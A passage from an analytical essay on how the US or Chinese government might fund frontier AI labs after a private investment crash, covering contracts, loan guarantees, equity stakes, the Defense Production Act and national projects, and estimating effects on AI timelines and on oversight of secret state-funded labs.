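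The Chinese government also has more ways to act quickly. It can tell state banks to keep lending, ask state-owned companies to buy a lab's shares, and press Alibaba or Tencent to take over a rival. The party has committed itself to technological independence, so it would find it hard to let the whole industry fail. Labs that have made few promises to buy compute years ahead would also have less to default on. OpenAI's compute commitments are many times larger than anything a Chinese lab of MiniMax's size could have taken on.

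But Chinese labs also depend on private investors, and Z.ai's 40% fall shows how quickly those investors can change their minds. Local governments would have to rescue companies while their own income was weak, and the old debts owed to SenseTime suggest they may not pay on time. A government might also decide that today's models are good enough for surveillance, administration and factories. Those models are free to download, so nobody would lose access to them if the labs stopped making new ones.

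More importantly, a crash in the United States would remove much of what Chinese labs have been following. They could still use existing American models, and they might reach the old frontier within a year or so. They would then be like Soviet computer makers if IBM had stopped releasing new machines. They could no longer wait for someone else to show what worked, so they would have to pay for more failed experiments themselves. If Nvidia slowed down too, Chinese chip makers would have fewer improvements to imitate.

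China could therefore gain on the United States during a crash even as frontier AI advanced more slowly. That might be enough for a government worried mainly about its rival. To lead while keeping up the old pace of progress, China would need much more money than its labs have needed so far. OpenAI's expected compute bill for 2026 alone is about six times the registered capital of China's national AI fund.

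## How could a government take over the bill?

The US government could fund frontier AI in many ways, from signing another software contract to buying a lab outright. It already uses the less drastic ones, mostly to buy access to existing models. Only Congress could provide enough money to develop new models on a large scale, and even some supporters of a national AI project doubt that the government could cover the whole cost.

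### Ordinary contracts

Contracts need the least political effort. Congress votes money to a department each year for broad purposes, and officials sign contracts within those limits. Research money can pay a lab to build something new. Operations and maintenance money pays for training, repairs and most of the AI software commanders use. Officials normally have to commit this money within a year, so they can use it to rent an existing model but can't promise a lab much about the next one.

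In 2026 the Pentagon's operations money ran short just as the White House was ordering agencies to use more AI. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June on rapid AI adoption and a presidential memorandum three days later that told every national security agency to speed up. But the US had been at war with Iran since 28 February. By May the Pentagon put the war's cost at $29 billion, a figure it admitted was incomplete, and the Navy was cutting exercises and flight hours. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $17.3 billion for military operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. The request included no money specifically for the AI software that agencies had just been told to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

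Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI software for military planning, and he acknowledges that his company would benefit from the funding he recommends. His warning that the shortage could stall AI adoption depends on his judgement, though the budget figures don't. The shortage didn't stop the cheapest kind of adoption, since 1.7 million people had used the Pentagon's chatbot portal by late September.

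The administration had also built parts of its 2027 plan on a one-time bill with about $350 billion for defence, which leading Republican appropriators resisted. By November, senators had moved nearly $69 billion of one-time requests into the regular annual budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Annual funding is steadier, but it can arrive late. The military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under a continuing resolution, which the committee says had never happened before. This kind of stopgap law broadly holds spending at the previous year's level and normally blocks new programmes, so a lab whose costs multiply every year could not keep growing under one.

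### Promises to keep buying

The Pentagon can also commit to buying something for several years, usually up to five, though Congress has to approve large commitments individually. The Senate bill includes $40.6 billion for new multi-year contracts covering nine kinds of munitions, such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's compute costs at its third-quarter rate, so Congress is willing to make commitments of this size for weapons.

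However, the law on these contracts requires a stable design and a need that is unlikely to change much. A Tomahawk missile meets those conditions better than an AI model that its developer will replace within months. Computing capacity also meets them better than a model does. If the government promised to rent a data centre for five years, the owner could use that promise to borrow the money to build it. AI progress would then depend on whether researchers used the machines to develop new models or analysts used them for inference.

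The government can guarantee a price as well as a quantity. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, an American rare earths producer, at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. This resembles the deal that kept IG Farben making petrol from coal. The weakness of both deals as models for AI is that they reward output of an existing product.

### Loan guarantees and the "backstop"

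With a loan guarantee, a private lender provides the money and the government repays it if the borrower can't. Federal agencies have to budget for the expected loss in advance, which is roughly:

expected loss = loan × chance of default × share the lender would lose

A full guarantee of the $34.5 billion borrowed for Anthropic's purchase of Google chips would cost $1.7 billion if lenders saw a 10% chance of default and expected to lose half their money in one. If a crash raised the chance of default to 50%, and a glut of used chips raised the expected loss to 70%, the guarantee would cost $12.1 billion. These percentages are only illustrative, but a guarantee is cheapest before a crash, when a lab needs it least.

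Congress would have to approve both the lending limit and the money for losses. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital finances companies important to defence. A House bill would let it lend $2.16 billion, backed by $216 million of appropriations, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). The whole programme could cover about 6% of Anthropic's chip deal.

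On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for chips and let the company borrow more against them. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout because the US had at least five major frontier companies and, he reasoned, others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

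OpenAI had come closer to asking for help than Altman's post suggested. In a letter on 27 October, it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers that supply the industry. Still, that is different from asking taxpayers to cover OpenAI's own debts.

Sacks's argument works if one lab fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if investors leave the whole industry, since the other labs would be short of money too. But a guarantee might not help much in that case, because it makes borrowing easier without bringing in revenue, which suits a lab with a temporary cash shortage. The borrowed money would also pay for chips and buildings, which the lab could use for either new models or existing customers.

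### Government stakes

A government that buys new shares gives a company cash that it never has to repay. The best-known recent American example, the government's stake in the chip maker Intel, provided little new cash. In August 2025 the government acquired about 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. According to Value the Markets' *US Government Eyes Strategic Investment in AI Companies*, it got them by converting grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories. Intel therefore gave up shares mostly for money it already expected to receive for free. By April 2026 the stake had risen in value by $26.5 billion, which helps to explain why the White House wanted others like it.

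Quantum computing, where companies have little revenue, is a better precedent for funding progress. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM and eight other companies about $2 billion in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists the $2 billion among the government's equity investments. But the department announced the deals as letters of intent, so the companies may not have received all the money.

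Most of the 2026 proposals for stakes in AI labs would have the labs give shares to the public, not receive government money. Trump confirmed in June that he was discussing ways to give the public "pieces" of the companies. Under the plan Deutscher describes, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion to the public, but donating it would not have raised any money for OpenAI's next model.

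Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the transfer compulsory. His bill, S. 4825, would give a public fund a one-time 50% stake in certain AI companies, with voting rights and board seats. The labs would get no cash this way either, and private investors might hesitate to invest more after losing half their shares.

A donated stake could still matter in a crash. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a financial incentive to help the labs grow. Households that received dividends might also press for a rescue. OpenAI's proposed fund would invest in frontier developers, so it could become a source of capital. It isn't clear whether Congress would control that money. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that Congress would have to appropriate earnings paid into the Treasury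 before anyone could spend them, but might not have to do so for a separate fund.

The legal basis for buying shares is also in dispute. The administration has used the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and converted loans to take stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s investment deals draw congressional scrutiny* (2026) reports an objection from Senator Jack Reed that the Defense Production Act allows the government to buy industrial resources for its own use but never mentions shares. Reed added that the White House budget office had asked Congress for explicit permission, which he took as a sign that it had doubts too.

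Senators have since proposed to give the Pentagon that permission, but not for AI. Their defence policy bill would limit a new investment account to minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, and cap each investment at $500 million, which would cover Anthropic's compute for less than five days. The account would start with $250 million, and appropriators would still have to approve it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026). In the House, Garcia's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* would let the Pentagon invest only in companies that could not raise more private equity, and would keep the government's total holding below 15%. The government could then help rescue a lab that had run out of private investors, but could not buy a stake in a successful one.

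### Compulsory priority

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept certain government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Congress doesn't have to vote on each order, but it must renew most of the act every few years. The act legally protects a company that delivers late to a private customer because it was obeying such an order.

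In a boom this power could be very useful to a national AI project, because the government could go to the front of the long queues for power equipment, grid connections and Nvidia's chips. It would still have to pay for what it ordered, with money from Congress. The act can deal with a shortage of chips, but after a crash the problem would be too few buyers. There might be no queue, so priority would be worth little.

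Another part of the act allows the president to fund production through grants, loans and purchases. The Pentagon has used this power on a small scale, providing $149 million to eight makers and suppliers of solid rocket motors and $29.9 million for a supply of gallium and scandium.

The government might also try to use the act on a lab directly. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic supply Claude on their terms. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this. Even if it does, it would get the Pentagon a model that already exists, and forcing a lab to invent a better one would be much harder.

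### Government-owned laboratories

The Energy Department owns the land and equipment at most of its laboratories, including Los Alamos, and sets their goals. Universities or companies run these laboratories under contract and employ the scientists, which lets them hire faster and pay more than the civil service can. Congress approves the budget every year.

Under this arrangement, the government could pay for new models directly, because developing them would be the laboratory's purpose. It has already taken a small step in this direction. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' computers and data and train AI models for science. The order provided no money of its own, and building scientific models is a narrower aim than a frontier lab's.

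Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and national security, spent a year examining what a national project would need. Harris and Harris (2025), who run the firm, interviewed more than a hundred specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee it. But most of the energy, defence and security experts they asked, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running frontier research day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommend that the government handle only supervision, security and control of the systems, in partnership with the existing labs.

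### One national project

The most intrusive option is to merge the leading labs into one project or take them over. A merger could make existing money go further by pooling the labs' chips, and the Defense Production Act has a procedure that can protect companies from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request. Outright nationalization would almost certainly need Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their June 2026 valuations would have cost at least $1.75 trillion, not including any new chips, which is over one and a half times the Senate defence bill.

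A failing lab would be much cheaper, and a president might not need a new law to buy one. After the Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers in December 2008, two administrations paid for one from a $700 billion fund that Congress had already created for the financial crisis. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors and owned 61% of it after a quick bankruptcy. But the rescue depended on that fund, and no similar fund exists for AI.

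The most official call for a national project came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Congress would give the government broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the commission proposed paying private companies and did not call for a new government laboratory like Los Alamos.

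Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that some form of government project will begin by 2027 or 2028 because a start-up can't protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) from Chinese spies, and because no chief executive should control what is effectively a weapon. He expects a joint venture or defence contracts rather than outright nationalization, and thinks Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars. He cites Covid as a precedent, when Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the country shutting down.

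The same share of GDP would now be over $3 trillion, so Congress could fund the whole American build-out for a year or two if it were frightened enough. But the Covid money mostly replaced lost income during an emergency that lawmakers expected to end. Keeping compute growing would require more money every year.

Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that AI is succeeding. In his account, the government steps in because revenue is soaring and new models alarm officials. If investors left because progress had stalled, officials might become less alarmed. His reasoning would apply better if a lab ran out of money for its contracts while models were still improving quickly.

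Harris and Harris wrote that the government could hardly pay for the whole project, since big technology companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of federal discretionary spending. The companies actually spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Harris and Harris suggest letting investors earn returns from models that the project can safely sell, with tax breaks if that isn't enough. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, ideally with money that doesn't expire at the end of the year. Their plan, the most detailed for a national project, therefore still relies on commercial returns to fund better AI. They think Congress might pay for everything only after AI had done something so alarming that it was too late to build a secure project.

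There are also good reasons to doubt that a national project is inevitable. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the final steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controlled much of the supply chain and was the only customer. If frontier AI is a general input that becomes militarily useful when combined with secret data and tools, the Pentagon can keep the data and tools secret and rent the model from a private company.

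The argument is less convincing for a model that can break into computer systems with little extra work, because such a model is almost a weapon itself. But when Anthropic built one, officials wanted to use it and did not take over the company. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but through 2026 the US government has acted like a customer and has sometimes shown interest in becoming a shareholder.

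### Would public money bring private money back?

Any of these methods would cost the government less if its money attracted private investment. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Congress that buying stakes in companies attracts such investment. He cited the Pentagon's $1 billion investment in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defence contractor that agreed to put in billions of its own. But L3Harris was responding to heavy demand for rocket motors, largely from governments, so the deal is weak evidence that buying stakes would attract private money to a technology whose customers have disappeared.

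Some similar evidence comes from China. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that, among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital, 71% received the government money first. Private investors may have taken the government money as a sign of quality. But the figure leaves out firms that received government money and never found a private investor, so it can't show how often government money attracted private investors.

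The best study is *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen. They examined whether companies spent more or less of their own money on research after government funding rose, using data on individual French firms and on industries across rich countries over about two decades. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. They therefore predicted each industry's funding from changes in the national military research budget and the industry's usual share of it. Military budgets rise and fall largely for political reasons, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 2001, which have little to do with any particular industry's prospects.

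One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5–6% more of their own money on research. Companies hired more researchers, so the extra spending didn't only raise existing researchers' pay. Productivity also rose. This is fairly strong evidence that defence research usually attracts private research instead of displacing it.

How much private money each public dollar attracts depends on how much of each there already is:

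extra private dollars per public dollar ≈ 0.5 to 0.6 × (private spending ÷ public spending)

An extra public dollar attracts $2.00–2.40 of private spending when companies spend four times as much as the government, and 50–60 cents when they spend the same amount. If a crash left the government spending four times as much as private investors, an extra dollar would attract only 13–15 cents, so the effect would be smallest when the government most needed it.

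The formula is less reliable when government funding is a very small or very large share of the total. Federal AI research funding was about $1.8 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's development compute alone was costing $24–29 billion a year. At those levels, the formula implies that each extra federal dollar would make Anthropic spend another $7–10, which is hard to believe. The study measured ordinary changes in research budgets, so it offers little evidence about a government that has become almost the only funder.

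A crash might make public money more effective in some ways. Labs would be short of cash, and a government project could easily hire unemployed engineers, so it would be less likely to take staff from private projects. But investors would have left because they doubted that customers would ever pay enough. A defence contract could keep a lab in business without changing their minds, especially if secrecy prevented the lab from selling the results. Public money would be more likely to bring investors back if it funded models that labs could also sell to ordinary customers.

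## What would state funding do to timelines?

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as completing a month of a programmer's work. If private investment collapsed, state funding would probably bring these milestones forward compared with no rescue, but most would still arrive later than if the boom had continued. The length of the delay depends mainly on whether researchers can keep improving their methods without using ever more chips, and the evidence on that is poor.

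### How money becomes capability

Labs get better models from more chips, better chips, better software and, increasingly, AI systems that do research.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that since 2018, most of the growth in compute for training frontier models has come from running more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and faster chips. Adding chips at this rate takes more money every year, so this source of growth would be the first to stop if funding stopped rising. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so sites already under construction could keep adding capacity for a while if somebody paid to finish them.

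Chips would keep improving, though probably more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, compared with its older estimate of 30%. But most of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For a period when chip makers have lost many of their customers, 30% is a safer assumption.

Better software, which here means training methods and data, lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That suggests software made training two to five times as efficient each year. Researchers and data cost much less than chips,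 so software progress could survive a funding crash better than progress that depends on buying more chips. But researchers still need compute to test their ideas.

AI systems that do research would also survive a crash, but running thousands of copies of one takes a lot of chips, and so does running the experiments they design.

### Growth on a flat budget

If compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to rise tenfold is:

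t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a little below Epoch AI's current figure for frontier training runs, a tenfold rise takes about 1.7 years. If a state instead holds spending flat and only replaces chips as they wear out, compute grows only as fast as the computing power each dollar buys. At 30% a year, a tenfold rise then takes about 8.8 years, and at 49% it takes about 5.8.

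Those times assume that the number of chips is already steady. Just after a boom in which spending doubled every year, few chips would be due for retirement. If chips lasted four years, the tenfold rise would then take about 6.6 years at the 30% rate.

Better software shortens these times. Researchers often combine the two in a single measure:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

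If software efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year when compute quadruples and 3.9-fold a year when spending is flat. A milestone two years away at the boom's pace would take 3.7 years on a flat budget. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, the same milestone would take 2.9 years on a flat budget. But if software progress slows as much as the growth in compute does, it would take more than ten years.

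Estimates of software progress don't narrow this range much. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- or fivefold a year from Meta's Llama models, but one of its confidence intervals includes no progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses what customers pay to reach a given test score and, after allowing for cheaper hardware, finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year. This estimate concerns running models, so it is better evidence of falling costs for preservation than for developing new models.

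### Does better software need more compute?

Much of the measured progress in software may come from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer designs at different scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the largest runs in the study's data attributes most of the total gain since 2017 to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, labs made an important discovery once and gained more from it each year by training larger models. If compute stopped growing, that source of progress would stop too, even if labs kept all their researchers.

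However, the conclusion extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs a hundred thousand times larger. The study also didn't test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks account for a large part of software progress. Labs now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models attempt tasks and get automatic feedback. A government could afford this spending much more easily than a new generation of data centres.

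Recent progress also suggests that capabilities depend on more than compute. Labs produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by changing how they trained models. Since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. But the technique would probably have failed on a model as small as GPT-2, so this progress also depended on years of earlier growth in compute.

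Distillation from a stronger model can make software progress look less dependent on compute than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first.

A flat budget would probably slow software progress but not stop it. The slowdown would take time to arrive because a lab would still have a backlog of ideas it hadn't tried at full scale. Good progress in the years immediately after a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the next five years would be as good.

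### What slower compute growth did in a forecast

The most direct study of this question uses the time horizon, a measure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model should complete half the time. It measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

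Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that software improves at a rate set by the compute available for experiments, with ideas getting harder to find over time. Compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates, so in their model the two are proportional:

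future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

All the growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. But if research staff keep increasing at the old rate, the estimated reduction in horizon growth is about 45% instead of 50%.

They applied this to OpenAI's own 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth stays near its trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown.

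That forecast is much milder than a crash. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so if compute grew only 30% a year, the horizon would also grow about 30% a year and double every 2.6 years. Going from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks would then take about nine years, compared with two on the old trend.

The nine-year estimate is probably too pessimistic. The researchers checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same training methods. Larger models had longer horizons, and a single slope fitted both families well. But this tests only the effect of training compute. The model also assumes that software progress depends on compute for experiments, and that assumption produces about half of the delay. Both have risen steadily together, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

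In the check, the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, which is one reason for more pessimism. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the projected date for AI to complete one-week tasks moved back by seven years instead of two.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, is less pessimistic about limits on compute. It predicts that they will slow growth somewhat, but that labs will make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. That is plausible if chips are scarce while money is plentiful, but in a funding crash labs would have less to invest in algorithms as well.

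Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expects compute growth to continue until 2030 and lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. It describes a downturn in which companies cut spending on training and focus on cheaper inference because capabilities have stalled and existing models bring in most of the returns. If capabilities had stalled, state money would achieve less too.

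### Four scenarios

The table compares four ways funding could develop over the next several years. The spending figures come from the labs' compute bills in late 2026 and from Berg and Ho's estimate of an Apollo-sized budget. The effects on timelines are relative to continued private funding.

| Scenario | Spending per year | Growth in frontier compute | Effect on timelines | Weakest assumption |
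|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding continues | Nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, and rising | About 4× a year at the leading labs | None (the baseline) | Sales keep up with the labs' commitments |
| Crash, no replacement | Perhaps $20–30 billion on development, from sales | At most 1.3–1.5× a year once unfinished sites are complete | Later, probably by years | Labs can spare that much while paying for old contracts |
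| Crash, state sustains one or two labs | $25–90 billion | 1.3–1.5× a year, from a higher level | Later than the baseline, sooner than with no rescue | The money goes to new models and arrives every year |
| Consolidated Apollo-scale project | $244–267 billion | One jump of 4–5×, then about 1.2–1.5× a year | Sooner for milestones within about 18 months, later for the rest | Officials can gather the chips quickly and run the research well |

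Baseline growth could slow even without a crash. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading labs, but the cost of continuing keeps rising. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an informal forecast, predicts that growth will slow after data-centre campuses reach 5 gigawatts, because a campus that size would cost about $200 billion. If private growth slows around 2028 anyway, a crash in 2027 would set progress back less than the table implies.

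Without replacement funding, some development would continue. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026. A fifth of that would be $26 billion, roughly what Anthropic's development alone was costing. Whether they could spend that much on development would depend on their creditors. A lab that owes more for data centres than its customers pay might have no money for research until it had gone through bankruptcy.

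State money would bring milestones forward more after a crash than during a boom. Suppose that after a crash, a government doubled the development budget of a lab whose compute would otherwise have grown by 30% a year. Once the new chips were running, the lab would have the compute it would otherwise have reached 2.6 years later. In a boom with fourfold annual growth, the same doubling would save only six months. After a crash, the doubling would also save only about six months if software efficiency kept tripling every year whatever the budget, because the lab would then be progressing fairly quickly without the extra money.

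A consolidated project would start with the opposite problem, a big advantage that soon ran out. At fourfold annual growth, a fivefold jump in compute, the most that Berg and Ho expected from pooling chips, is worth about 14 months of progress. But the project would then grow more slowly than private labs would have done. If its compute grew by 30% a year, the private trend would overtake it after about 1.4 years:

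5 × 1.3ᵗ = 4ᵗ, so t = ln(5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 1.4

The project could use its early lead for one very large training run. If that run was enough to reach the project's target milestone, consolidation would bring the milestone forward. The project would need to move fast, because a year of delay would use up most of the lead. But Congress would have to pass the budget, and the labs would have to combine teams and software that weren't designed to work together.

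### If AI does the research

All these delays would shrink if AI systems could do enough of the research themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours, so the best models were probably close to the tens-of-hours range.

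In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI development at one lab, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. It also provides little evidence about open-ended work without clear answers.

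Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute accounts for part of the growth in effective compute, so if it grows no faster than before, software has to improve two or three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they were about ten times faster. Staff gave informal estimates of about twelve times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses similar reasoning and finds that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

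For a lab living on state money, the question is how far this extra labour could replace compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a lab whose research compute fell to a third could keep its pace if its labour became two and a half times as productive. AI may already have provided more than that, so a lab with a reduced budget might still improve its software faster than it did in 2024. Matching the pace of a boom would be much harder, because labour would have to become another 3.1 times as productive for each year that research compute stayed flat instead of quadrupling. Over two years, that compounds to almost tenfold, about the whole speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic so far.

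Tadepalli also argues that METR overstates AI's share of the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, which adds to the acceleration. Counting this compute reduces AI's share to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments use compute too. If he is right, a crash would remove much of what has been speeding Anthropic up, even though it would still have its AI systems.

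A more extreme possibility is that AI improves itself at an increasing rate with little new hardware. This would happen if each doubling of the total research effort to date more than doubled software efficiency. With smaller gains, progress would gradually slow. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of that threshold and leans towards compute being a strong bottleneck, but its analyst gives about a 15% chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year of automation. The model used by Whitfill and colleagues assumes this cannot happen.

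The timing of a crash therefore matters. In 2025, a state that kept one lab running on a fixed budget would mostly have preserved it. A few years later, the same rescue might preserve a lab that could keep speeding up its research on the chips it already had. Timelines with modest state funding could then be almost as short as if no private money had been lost. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt the long delays in the table, though nobody has yet seen an automated lab work through a shortage of compute.

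### War over Taiwan

Money also wouldn't help if there were no chips to buy. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply. Epoch AI lists war among the outside events that could disrupt investment in AI. A war over Taiwan would affect more than investment, because even a government with an unlimited budget would need years to build replacement factories.

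The existing chips would last for a while. If spending had doubled every year before the war, chips improved by 30% a year and each lasted four years, total compute would be down only 4% after one year without deliveries, 13% after two and 37% after three. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer than usual, which would slow the decline.

A war would also greatly increase strategic demand. The US government might pool the remaining chips, which could give one project several times as much compute as any lab had before. Or it could use most of them to run existing models for urgent military purposes, leaving little for development. Either way, the outcome would depend much more on who controlled the chips than on the size of the budget. China would start with fewer chips, but it has more experience of managing with those it makes itself.

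### Progress that forecasters can't see

State funding could also make timelines harder to estimate. Forecasters already depend on what the labs choose to reveal. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR says Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

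Small differences in disclosure can change a forecast. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to two.

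A classified project could hide the advances that would matter most on a limited budget, such as a better training method or a team of AI researchers. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from its buildings and power supply, and Epoch AI has done this for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which it puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. During a boom, rising compute gives forecasters a rough idea of how fast capability is growing. It would be a weaker guide to a state-funded lab that progressed mainly through software, because the lab's models would improve while its data centres looked much the same from year to year.

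If state-funded projects were secret, forecasters might mistake a lack of public releases for a lack of progress and lengthen their timelines when they should shorten them. They could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a struggling project because they knew only its budget.

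## What would state funding do to oversight?

Secrecy about a state-funded lab would hinder not only forecasters but also Congress, the courts, regulators and the public, who need to know what an AI developer is doing before they can constrain it. State funding would give Congress more power over frontier AI, because Congress could cut off the money. But it would also remove investors, who make companies publish a great deal, and bring more of the work under legal exemptions for defence. The US government has a poor record of overseeing its own secret programmes, so effective oversight would depend heavily on the conditions Congress attached to the money.

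### What investors can make a lab reveal

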